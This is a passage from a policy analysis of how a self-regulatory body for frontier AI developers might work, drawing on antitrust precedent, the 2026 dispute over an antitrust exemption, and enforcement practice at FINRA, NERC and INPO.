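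Thomas rejects admitting foreign developers as members. Foreign nationals generally can't get the security clearances that the most sensitive cyber and biological tests would require, and Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for the American market. Foreign developers would have to comply without a vote, as foreign companies listed on US stock exchanges already do.

His plan puts the legal duty on the American businesses that supply the model. The statute would bar cloud hosts, resellers and deployers from offering access to a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified the version used in the United States. Open-weight models need a different arrangement because their developers have no reason to cooperate. The supervisor would keep a registry of cleared models, tested at public expense, and companies could deploy only those on the list. Each deployer would have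 to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. Anyone who wanted to resubmit a failed model with a fix would pay for the new test.

This would work reasonably well for businesses, which buy through a few large suppliers and have lawyers. It would do little to stop someone from downloading a model and running it at home, and Thomas concedes that no scheme can fully stop a determined user. He argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. He may be right about ordinary accidents, but a would-be bioweapon maker is unlikely to use a compliant corporate account. In the long run he favours Google's suggestion that each country test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals. That would require more trust between the United States and China than exists today.

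### Pressure without a statute

All of this needs an act of Congress, but several weaker measures, including government purchasing rules, do not. Thomas suggests that once a voluntary SRO has written testing guidelines and CAISI has approved them, federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that comply. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article published through George Washington University, also proposes linking benchmarks to procurement. The government is a prestigious customer but a small one. The Defense Department's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were capped at $200 million each, and a developer that sells mainly to consumers could do without such a deal. A procurement rule would put more pressure on developers if it also covered the models that federal contractors use in their own work.

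Insurance helped push nuclear operators into INPO, but AI has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's mutual insurers. In late 2025 several large insurers instead asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary corporate policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has no reason to inspect it.

Cloud access would be the strongest private means of compelling developers to join, because most rent their computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Those three could refuse to serve any developer that stayed out of SAFA. They also have stakes in the outcome. Google is one of SAFA's founders, and *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical newsletter by aicentral, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27 percent and notes that Amazon owns part of Anthropic. A cloud company that cut off its own partner's rivals in the name of safety would risk an antitrust suit.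 Meta and xAI could mostly ignore the threat because they run large data centres of their own.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer-protection and antitrust law, offers a narrower option. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which discusses the Accord, notes that the FTC may be able to punish a company for breaking its public commitments. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but companies face no penalty for declining to make them.

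### What rivals may agree among themselves

Without a statute, a self-regulator is legally a group of competitors making an agreement, and section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those that fix prices or plainly restrict output, as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. *Governing AI Without Agencies* calls antitrust the central legal limit on private self-regulation.

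*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) limited how a self-regulatory body may punish an outsider. Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who did not belong to the Exchange, depended on private telephone lines to several of its member firms. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect him and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held that this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. Congress had given the Exchange a duty to regulate itself, which could justify some such actions, but not one taken without notice, an explanation or a chance to reply. SAFA would have a weaker defence than the Exchange had, because no statute gives it any duty.

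Later rulings were more lenient toward private groups. In 1975 the Court let the Exchange's members fix their commission rates, normally the clearest kind of antitrust violation, because the SEC had the power to supervise those rates. In 1985 it held that a cooperative's expulsion of a member is not automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something its competitors need. SAFA's founders are three of the leading developers, so they could not rely on the 1985 ruling if customers began to insist on SAFA's approval.

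*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) is the closer warning for a standards body. The society wrote a safety code for boilers that most states had adopted into law. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and it had begun to win customers from the dominant manufacturer. An executive of that manufacturer, who sat on the society's committee for the relevant part of the code, helped draft an inquiry to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The committee's chairman drafted a reply suggesting that such a device was unsafe, and the manufacturer's salesmen showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though its leaders had not approved the scheme and it had gained nothing from it.

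A body like SAFA would face the same danger whenever an engineer on loan from one developer interpreted a test that a rival's model had failed. Thomas would borrow staff from member companies for the committees that draft the rules. This would give the committees expertise, but the same arrangement ruined the boiler society's defence. The committees would need firm rules on conflicts of interest, and preferably an independent person to sign any ruling on a particular model.

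Good intentions are not much of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's briefing, therefore advises companies to invest jointly in safety research while each decides its own development timetable. It finds only partial protection in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which softens antitrust liability for some joint research and standard-setting. These precedents suggest a rough scale of risk for AI developers:

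| Agreement among developers | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Sharing attack methods, vulnerabilities and incident reports | Low risk; federal agencies approved similar sharing of cyber threat information in 2014 |
| Common tests, with each company deciding alone whether to release | Rule of reason; defensible if outsiders can take part and appeal |
| Asking cloud hosts or customers to refuse developers that don't join | Serious risk of an illegal boycott |
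| Joint release dates or limits on training | Highest risk; a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output |

SAFA's reported functions mostly fall in the first two rows. The slowdown that Hassabis and Amodei want the industry to be able to coordinate falls in the last row.

### The 2026 argument over an exemption

Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and a footnote mentioned waivers of antitrust restrictions. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

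Officials were unimpressed. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern and pointed to the 2014 statement on cyber threats as a possible model. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two leading enforcers from the Biden administration, agreed that existing law was sufficient. Kanter said legitimate safety work needed no exemption because antitrust law didn't prohibit it. A legal briefing on Mondaq reports all of these remarks and adds that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

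The companies also disagreed about whether they needed a waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said Anthropic had proposed a limited one but that the three companies didn't need it to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Lehane and Amodei were probably both right, because they were talking about different kinds of cooperation. Writing common tests and certifying auditors shouldn't need a waiver, but agreeing to train more slowly probably would.

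The harshest attack from inside the industry came from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI to businesses and governments. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published under his name the day after Amodei's essay, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but doesn't want a few Californian companies to write them. David Sacks also called it a "cartel", and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the exemption request a ruse. Cohere competes with the companies it accuses, so its complaint is self-interested too, although that doesn't make it wrong.

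The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that on 18 September, subscribers to four AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google without waiting for the agencies. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and his rivals' public endorsements as evidence of an illegal agreement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they accept that development should slow for safety, but object to companies deciding this in private and say that subscribers would get less for their money. Public praise for a proposal is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but the suit shows why informal approval from Woodward would not be enough, since agency guidance doesn't stop private parties from suing.

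The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, and the most common view was that existing law could be adequate if the agencies explained how it applied. One contributor warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They began an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026 but had not issued new ones by the summer, according to aicentral.

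SAFA's founders could test Woodward's offer by asking for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The letter would not bind courts or private plaintiffs, but a court might give it some weight. The request would also force the founders to write down what SAFA will do to a company that fails a test or refuses to take one.

Congress could still go further. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to let AI laboratories share threat information, though Mills writes for a minor news site and the claim needs confirmation. Lawmakers have no general objection to antitrust exemptions, since the Senate voted 77–22 in late September for one that would cover college sports (Skadden, *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda*, 2026).

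Thomas proposes a route that needs no new law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take under the agreement. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Thomas would use it to create a provisional SRO that would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve.

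The Act's requirements make this difficult. The president must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must find, after consulting the FTC's chairman, currently Ferguson, that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A narrow agreement on AI-enabled cyberattacks might pass these tests, but a general slowdown almost certainly would not under this administration.

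### Do the rules protect the incumbents?

Ferguson's remark rests on an old objection, that large companies welcome regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals more. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that an audit costs roughly the same whatever the auditor finds, so a large company can absorb the cost easily and a startup can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise predicts that heavy rules will strangle new companies.

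Supporters reply that the threshold exempts small firms. This is a good answer for most startups, because a company that builds products on someone else's model, or trains modest models of its own, would never come near 10^26 operations. Thomas wants the threshold low enough to include startups that build new frontier models, so that they have a say in the rules, and he thinks taking part would cost them very little compared with computing.

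Whether that last claim holds depends on what the SRO demands. A few weeks of testing and an annual audit would add little to the cost of a $140 million training run. But The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. If that became the expected standard, oversight would cost more each year than a training run at the threshold, which would be a heavy burden for a new entrant. The figure comes from a hostile opinion piece and reflects the needs of a very large company, so it's closer to an upper limit than a forecast. An SRO could avoid the problem by scaling its demands to the developer's size and the model's risk.

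In critics' historical examples, gatekeepers kept newcomers out by using their discretion to refuse or ignore them, and the cost of safety rules was not the barrier. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. Gomez cites the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC gave three of them an official status without publishing any criteria for earning it, and 25 years later there were still only three. The standard remedy is a duty like FINRA's to admit qualified brokers, with an appeal to the SEC. SAFA's founders have announced nothing like it.

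Companies that make open-weight models and are too large for a threshold to exempt, including Meta, have the most to fear. A requirement to test a model and monitor it after release suits a developer that keeps the model on its own servers, but a developer that has published its model can't withdraw it or watch how people use it. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the calls for a slowdown came at a "very suspicious" time, just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting American ones. She also thinks the companies' safety concerns are real. Commercial interest and concern for safety can lead to the same rule, so the rule has to be judged on whether it targets a risk that open models increase. Thomas's publicly funded registry does better by this test than SAFA's plan, because it gives developers of open models a route to approval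 that doesn't depend on their competitors.

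## From inspection to penalty at FINRA and NERC

An SRO with legal authority over a firm still has to catch the firm breaking a rule, prove it and impose a penalty that survives an appeal. FINRA can compel evidence and punishes hundreds of individual brokers a year. NERC mostly relies on companies to report their own mistakes, checks that they fix them, and fines relatively few.

### A broker's case at FINRA

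In July 2006 John Saad, who worked for a brokerage in Atlanta, claimed expenses for a business trip he hadn't taken and for a mobile phone he had bought for someone else. His employer found out and dismissed him. Brokerages have to tell the regulator when a broker leaves and why, and many cases begin with such a notice.

FINRA also examines every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. It received 11,908 complaints directly from investors in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*. It uses software to analyze trading records, which averaged 716 billion market events a day that year.

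Investigators rely on Rule 8210, which requires firms and their staff to hand over records and to testify, under oath if asked. FINRA doesn't need a court order, but the rule generally binds only its members and their staff, so investigators can't use it on a customer or an outside bank. Anyone who ignores a request can expect to be barred from the industry. Investigators still can't get records that don't exist. In a case that FINRA (2025) published in September, a firm couldn't produce all the messages that investigators wanted when reviewing a customer's complaint. It later moved its staff to a system that preserved their messages.

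Most cases end in a settlement. The firm signs a letter accepting FINRA's findings and a sanction, and gives up its right to a hearing. FINRA (2025) reported that Cash App Investing accepted a censure and a $375,000 fine this way in October 2025, without admitting or denying the findings. The firm's procedure for cutting off departing employees' access to its systems had missed a database that one of its representatives built. Even settlements can take years. The messaging case has a file number that begins with 2022, apparently the year FINRA opened it, and the outcome appeared three years later.

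If the two sides can't agree, FINRA's enforcement staff need approval from a separate office before they can file a complaint. A hearing officer employed by FINRA then hears the case with two panellists from the industry. In Saad's case the panel barred him for breaking a rule that requires "high standards of commercial honor". The National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, upheld the bar in 2009, as did the SEC in 2010. In 2013 a federal appeals court sent the case back because the SEC had ignored points in Saad's favour, including that his employer had dismissed him before the regulator caught him. The court sent it back again in 2017 so that the SEC could consider a new Supreme Court ruling on penalties. The court upheld the bar in 2020, fourteen years after Saad made the false claims.

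Few cases take that long, and the delay didn't help Saad much. Under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC suspends a fine but not a bar or an expulsion, so a barred broker stays out of the business during the appeal. FINRA also expects firms to respond to a case before it is over. In October 2025, FINRA (2025) faulted an executive who did not consider supervising a representative more closely until two months after a hearing panel found serious misconduct.

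FINRA's own counts for the five years to 2024 are:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Restitution to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
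| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |

FINRA expelled only four of its more than 3,000 firms in 2024, but it barred 182 people and suspended another 354. It can hurt a broker far more easily than a large brokerage, because a barred broker loses a career. The table omits the many investigations that FINRA closed informally. *Key Statistics* also gives no number of examinations, although it reports that staff reviewed 75,125 advertisements. FINRA employs roughly 4,000 people.

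For 2025 the best available figures come from the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counted 431 disciplinary actions, down from 552 in 2024. Its totals are lower than FINRA's, probably because FINRA also counts minor rule violations and cases it handles for stock exchanges. Fines nevertheless rose from $59 million to $75 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). One very large fine explains the rise. Without it, fines would have fallen 15 percent, according to PLANADVISER's *FINRA Had Fewer Cases, More Settlement Money in 2025*. That implies a fine of about $25 million, so it was presumably the $26 million that the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay in March 2025.

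The number of FINRA cases rose after the 2008 financial crisis and has fallen steadily over the past decade, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Executives at small firms have complained privately for years that FINRA targets them because they can't afford to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire as actions against firms* (2026).

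FINRA keeps the fines it collects, which gives it a financial interest in imposing them. To limit that incentive, it restricts the money to certain purposes and reports each year on how it spends the money. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $62.3 million of eligible spending in a category that includes capital projects required by new legal rules, and $22.6 million on investor education, help with compliance and staff training.

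### A utility's case at NERC

NERC leaves most inspection to six nonprofit regional entities, each covering part of the grid. A typical case starts when a company itself discovers that it has broken a written standard.

One of the standards that companies break most often, FAC-008, concerns facility ratings, the maximum load that a line or transformer can safely carry. If a rating is too high, operators may send power through a line that is about to overheat. A circuit can carry no more than its lowest-rated component allows, so a company has to check every component. Orange and Rockland, a utility northwest of New York City, had failed to do this. It also hadn't always checked that finished work matched the design documents, according to *Orange and Rockland Utilities, Inc. (ORU) Assessed a Penalty of $102,000*, a summary by the compliance consultancy Certrec.

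A company that finds such a fault reports it to its regional entity. The entity can also discover breaches itself through scheduled audits and spot checks. Its staff confirm that the company broke a standard, judge how much risk the breach posed to the grid, and choose one of these outcomes:

- A **compliance exception** closes a breach that posed minimal risk. The company fixes the fault, and the regional entity keeps a record without imposing a fine.
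- **Find, Fix, Track** is a similar process for minimal or moderate risks, also without a fine.
- A **notice of penalty** covers the rest. NERC sends FERC a brief spreadsheet entry for simpler cases and a full notice for serious ones.

On every route the company must correct the fault and take steps to prevent another. For more serious breaches it agrees to a mitigation plan with dated milestones, and the regional entity checks that it has met them. A company that disputes the finding can ask for a hearing, appeal within NERC and then go to FERC and a federal court. Most companies settle. A penalty takes effect 30 days after NERC files the notice, unless FERC decides to review it or the company appeals. Orange and Rockland, which had cooperated throughout and had no relevant earlier breaches, settled for $102,000.

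### Working out a fine

NERC drafters give each requirement in a standard a violation risk factor of lower, medium or high, based on how much harm a breach could do to the grid. They also write violation severity levels for each requirement, which can be lower, moderate, high or severe. These levels measure how badly a company missed the requirement, according to NERC's *Violation Severity Level Guidelines*. The facility ratings requirement has a medium risk factor, and its severity level depends on the share of a company's ratings that are wrong. Severity is lower if the share is 5 percent or less, moderate if it is over 5 and up to 10 percent, high if it is over 10 and up to 15 percent, and severe if it is above 15 percent.

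The risk factor and the severity level together give a range for the base penalty. These are the ranges in NERC's original table, from when the legal maximum was $1 million a day:

| Risk factor | Lower severity | Moderate severity | High severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $1,000–$3,000 | $2,000–$7,500 | $3,000–$15,000 | $5,000–$25,000 |
| Medium | $2,000–$30,000 | $4,000–$100,000 | $6,000–$200,000 | $10,000–$335,000 |
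| High | $4,000–$125,000 | $8,000–$300,000 | $12,000–$625,000 | $20,000–$1,000,000 |

Suppose a utility reports that 12 percent of its ratings have been wrong for 200 days. The breach has a medium risk factor and high severity, so the penalty range is $6,000 to $200,000. The regional entity starts near the middle, at $100,000. It adds 25 percent because the utility committed a similar breach a few years earlier, which makes $125,000. It then subtracts 30 percent because the utility reported itself, cooperated and settled, which leaves a fine of $87,500.

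The percentages in this example are only illustrative. NERC's sanction guidelines recommend a range for each factor, but staff can depart from it using their professional judgement, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Considerations in Applying Credit in Penalty Assessments for an Entity's Cooperation* (2022). ReliabilityFirst, the regional entity for parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic, says it often gives credit to companies that cooperate early. FERC ordered NERC to explain how it weighs factors such as a company's size, the length of a breach and management's involvement, and to submit any "tools or formulae" it used, JD Supra reports.

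The legal maximum is far higher. eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*, an unofficial but continuously updated online copy of the federal rule, put it at $1,584,648 per violation per day as of August 2026. The 200-day breach in the example could therefore draw a penalty of about $317 million, roughly 3,600 times the fine. Actual fines for bad ratings are close to the one in the example. Certrec lists $82,000 for MidAmerican Energy and $120,000 for Florida Power & Light.

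A longer breach doesn't necessarily bring a larger fine. In a case that Certrec summarizes, Cooperative Energy, an electric cooperative in the Southeast, had been in breach for 5,987 days, more than 16 years. The regional entity increased the penalty because the cooperative's earlier mitigation plan had failed to catch the problem, then gave it credit for cooperating. Certrec's list shows a $20,000 fine for the cooperative, apparently in the same case, which works out to $3.34 a day.

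The largest penalties cover many breaches at once. In January 2019, NERC filed notice of a $10 million penalty against a utility it did not name, for 127 breaches of cybersecurity standards. That averages about $79,000 per breach, in line with the ordinary cases.

### Why most grid breaches end without a fine

In the first half of 2025, the regional entities received reports of 863 possible breaches, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025). The companies themselves had found nearly 80 percent of them. Fewer than 10 percent of the cases the regional entities finished in that period posed a moderate or serious risk.

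NERC was stricter in the early years of mandatory standards, when it sent even trivial breaches through the penalty process and built up a backlog of thousands of cases. FERC approved Find, Fix, Track in 2012 and compliance exceptions in 2015 so that staff could focus on more serious breaches. NERC is still working through the backlog, which fell by nearly half in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026).

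The best argument for the policy is that it keeps utilities reporting their breaches. A utility that expects a fine for every fault it reports has a reason to stop looking for them. Many of the breaches are also slips in routine tasks, such as installing security updates or cancelling the access of people who have left. Five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 breaches in 2025, while the most-broken operating standard accounted for 89. A company with thousands of devices will miss an update now and then, however careful it is. Companies also fix breaches fairly quickly. Over the past five years, about 80 percent of completed repairs took less than six months from the date of the report, although that figure leaves out unfinished repairs.

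One argument against correcting breaches without a penalty is that a company loses nothing by putting off compliance until someone notices. The facility ratings standard has been among the three most-broken operating standards for five years running, so correcting one company evidently doesn't do much to warn the others. The high rate of self-reporting is also ambiguous, because nobody knows how many breaches went unfound. NERC notes that fewer than 16 percent of the moderate and serious cases involved an earlier breach that counted as aggravating. But staff decide which earlier breaches count, so the figure is weak evidence that corrections last.

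FERC provides some check on whether regional entities classify cases too leniently. In one annual review, FERC and NERC staff together examined 32 of 173 Find, Fix, Track cases (McMillan, *NERC Annual Compliance Report Highlights*). FERC staff also run their own cybersecurity audits, and in the 2025 fiscal year they found that most procedures met the standards but some possible breaches remained (Troutman Pepper Locke, *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*). In December 2024 FERC ordered NERC to propose measures for judging its enforcement programme. It is surprising that FERC still needed to ask for these more than 17 years after the standards became mandatory. NERC responded in its *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025).

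Correction without punishment probably makes sense for faults that a company can repair before they hurt anyone. It makes much less sense when the harm can't be undone, or when a company had a strong commercial reason to break the rule.

### What an AI examiner would need

Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for an AI self-regulator. The proposals generally call for models to meet a standard before deployment, but they don't specify who would check or what would happen if a developer disputed the result. In his design, examiners who work separately from the technical staff designing the tests would audit a developer's whole process, from choosing training data to monitoring after release. If a developer contested a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy, and only rare, intractable disputes would go to a formal hearing. The developer could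 then appeal to the SRO's board, to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. The design combines NERC's preference for correction with FINRA's multiple levels of appeal.

A developer would first need to know what counts as a breach. An examiner could use dates and logs to enforce a rule such as "run the cyberattack test on every model above the threshold before anyone uses it, and keep the results for five years". NERC's severity levels could be adapted to this rule, so that filing the results late might be rated lower, testing an earlier version of the model high, and skipping the test severe. A rule against deploying an "unreasonably dangerous" model would be much harder to enforce, because experts don't agree on how dangerous is too dangerous. Google's FARO plan avoids this problem by checking whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, but a company could then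 make compliance easier by writing an undemanding framework.

Vague rules can work once enough cases have settled their meaning. FINRA barred Saad under a rule about commercial honor, but decades of decisions had established what that rule covered. An AI body with around five members would take a long time to build up that many decisions, so it would need to start with narrow rules and published examples of what breaks them.

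Examiners would also need access to unreleased models. Developers use new models internally, for example to write code and run experiments, and never release some of them. Hassabis's plan and Google's both tie their main checks to a model's release, so a dangerous model could run inside a company for months without triggering one. Thomas would require models used only by their developer to pass the same safety tests. This is the right rule, though it would be harder to enforce than a check before release, because internal use isn't public. The body would need a power like Rule 8210's to demand training records, logs of internal use and interviews with engineers. It would also need rules on what records developers must keep, or it would end up like the investigators who asked for messages that the brokerage hadn't saved.

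Hassabis has suggested keeping some of the tests secret from the laboratories. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them, deliberately or by letting the test material leak into its training data, and the score is then a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. But keeping the tests secret is difficult. If examiners send questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. If the developer hands over a copy of the model, the examiners have to protect an extremely valuable file from theft. The easiest compromise is probably to leave the model on the developer's servers, forbid the developer from logging the test, and replace the questions regularly.

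Keeping test questions secret also conflicts with the right to appeal. A utility accused of bad ratings can see the evidence and dispute it line by line. A developer that fails a hidden test will want to see the questions, if only to check that the examiners marked its answers fairly. The body could reveal only the questions behind the failure and retire them afterwards, or let an independent expert review the whole test in confidence. The first option uses up good questions, and under the second a company would have to accept a costly ruling on evidence it has never seen. Any AI body that uses hidden tests will have to choose between them, and none of the 2026 plans specifies how.

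Good examiners would be expensive but affordable. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a skilled AI engineer's pay. A hundred examiners at that rate would cost $100 million a year, less than renting the compute for one training run at the 10^26 threshold. An AI body would have so few members that it wouldn't need FINRA's thousands of staff, but its examiners would have to be skilled enough to notice when a developer's own tests were weak.

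Speed would be harder to achieve. FINRA took about three years to settle the messaging case, and a leading AI model may have successors within months, so it could be obsolete before a penalty was final. Both existing bodies have emergency powers. FINRA can seek a temporary order to stop misconduct, with a hearing within about two weeks, and a regional entity can direct a utility to act at once if the grid is in danger. An AI body would need a similar power, probably to place a short hold on a model, with a quick appeal to someone independent. It could treat late paperwork or a missing log as NERC treats a missed security update, but a developer could not undo the release of an open-weight model after thousands of people had downloaded it.

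### Penalties large enough to matter

A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day. NERC's maximum legal penalty of $1.58 million a day is less than 1.5 percent of that. All the FINRA fines that Eversheds Sutherland counted for 2025 equal about 16 hours of the developer's revenue. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, or roughly 13 minutes of revenue.

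Large utilities are already in this position. Georgia Power settled with its regional entity for $175,000, according to RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6*, and the company earns that much in under ten minutes. But a utility has a regulated income and gains little by cutting corners on a rating. An AI developer that skips a month of testing could beat a rival to market and win customers permanently. A fixed cap set by Congress would soon be too small, so the cap should probably be a share of revenue. The European Union's AI Act does this for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for the $40 billion developer.

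Delay may be a better deterrent than money. If a new model stays ahead of its rivals for four months, a one-month hold takes away a quarter of its lead and gives the developer time to fix the problem. Thomas has the SRO impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, and leaves large fines and the suspension of models already in use to the supervising agency. This division is sensible for a new body whose authority members might challenge, but it makes the SRO's threats credible only if the agency is willing to carry them out. Permanent expulsion would be an even less credible threat. FINRA can expel a small brokerage without customers elsewhere noticing, but no government is likely to shut down one of five frontier developers whose models hospitals, banks and its own departments use every day.

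Thomas's proposal also resembles FINRA's practice of penalizing individuals. He suggests that the SRO could require a licence for the safety officers who sign off on a model's evaluations. Because losing the licence would cost an officer part of a career, the requirement might make a safety team more willing to refuse a bad instruction. The threat may be weaker than FINRA's, though, because a barred broker can't easily work elsewhere in securities, while an engineer who lost a safety licence could quickly take another well-paid job in software. The licence requirement should also cover whoever decides to release the model. Otherwise the SRO would punish the safety officer for the chief executive's decision.

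With so few members, it would be hard to find impartial judges for a case. FINRA can choose two hearing panellists from an industry of more than 3,000 firms and expect neither to have much at stake in the result. Among five frontier developers, every panellist from the industry would work for a direct competitor of the accused, and a hold on one company's model would greatly benefit the other four. Thomas argues that this rivalry helps, because some developer will always want a given rule enforced on the others. He is probably right that rivals would file complaints, but they can't credibly decide them. Under his design, appeals go to a board on which the developers hold nearly half the seats, so the board would need a rule that only its independent members vote on cases against a particular company.

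## How INPO disciplines nuclear operators without legal penalties

INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant. Its inspectors rate each plant and tell the utility's chief executive what is wrong with it. If the executive does too little, INPO can take its findings to people the executive can't easily ignore, including the utility's board and insurer.

Outsiders rarely see how INPO disciplines operators because it keeps its evaluations confidential. The fullest public record concerns Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. In January 1988, the president of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's operator, sent the NRC a long letter from INPO, along with three years of field notes, ratings and correspondence (Austin, 1988).

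### A plant evaluation

INPO judges a plant against written performance objectives. In 1985, one objective was that managers and supervisors should monitor the station's activities so as to improve every aspect of its operation. An INPO evaluator therefore has to decide whether managers are doing enough, whereas a NERC auditor can count how many of a utility's ratings are wrong. In guidelines from 2005, INPO told members that it expected them to carry out the intent but that their methods could vary.

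An INPO team visited Peach Bottom for two weeks in December 1985. Two INPO staff and two peer evaluators from other utilities examined how the operators ran the plant. One evaluator followed a shift handover, wrote numbered notes on what each person did, and cited those notes to support the conclusions. Shortly after the handover, a control room supervisor thought a cooling-water pump was out of service when it was available. From such notes the team wrote a formal finding that operators weren't following the handover procedure, and a recommendation to managers. In all, the notes listed 431 shortcomings, 141 of which concerned people's performance.

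Before the exit meeting, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent extracts to Philadelphia Electric's chief executive, James Everett, and marked the most serious problems in the margin. The team presented its findings to the utility's executives on 7 January 1986. INPO gave Everett the overall rating separately, after the main meeting. In 1987 INPO defined its five ratings as follows:

| Rating | Meaning |
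|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent, with no significant weaknesses |
| 2 | Exemplary; meets industry standards of excellence in many areas |
| 3 | Meets the high standards that nuclear power requires, but needs to improve in a number of areas |
| 4 | Generally meets those standards, but has significant weaknesses in several areas |
| 5 | Falls below the industry's standard of acceptable performance, with a measurably smaller margin of safety |

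Peach Bottom received a 5. Since its previous evaluation, INPO had evaluated 44 other plants and given only three of them that rating.

INPO returns sooner to plants with low ratings. A small team went back to Peach Bottom in April 1986 to check on progress, and the next full evaluation came that October, earlier than normal. INPO also tracks problems that a plant has failed to fix. Peach Bottom had 26 repeated or carried-over findings in 1984, 25 in 1985 and 23 in 1986. INPO's procedures called for it to request a shutdown if it found a plant operating without an adequate margin of safety, but the operator could refuse.

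### Where the pressure comes from

INPO first relies on embarrassing chief executives in front of their peers. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes private meetings at which Pate showed the industry's chief executives how INPO had rated each plant, by name. Companies accepted this more easily because most utilities then sold power in separate territories, so they could not use a rival's bad rating to take its customers.

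A utility's directors can dismiss its chief executive, which the chief executives of other utilities can't do. But the directors may never see a rating that INPO gives only to the chief executive. By October 1987, INPO was attaching a note to its ratings that strongly urged each chief executive to share them with his directors.

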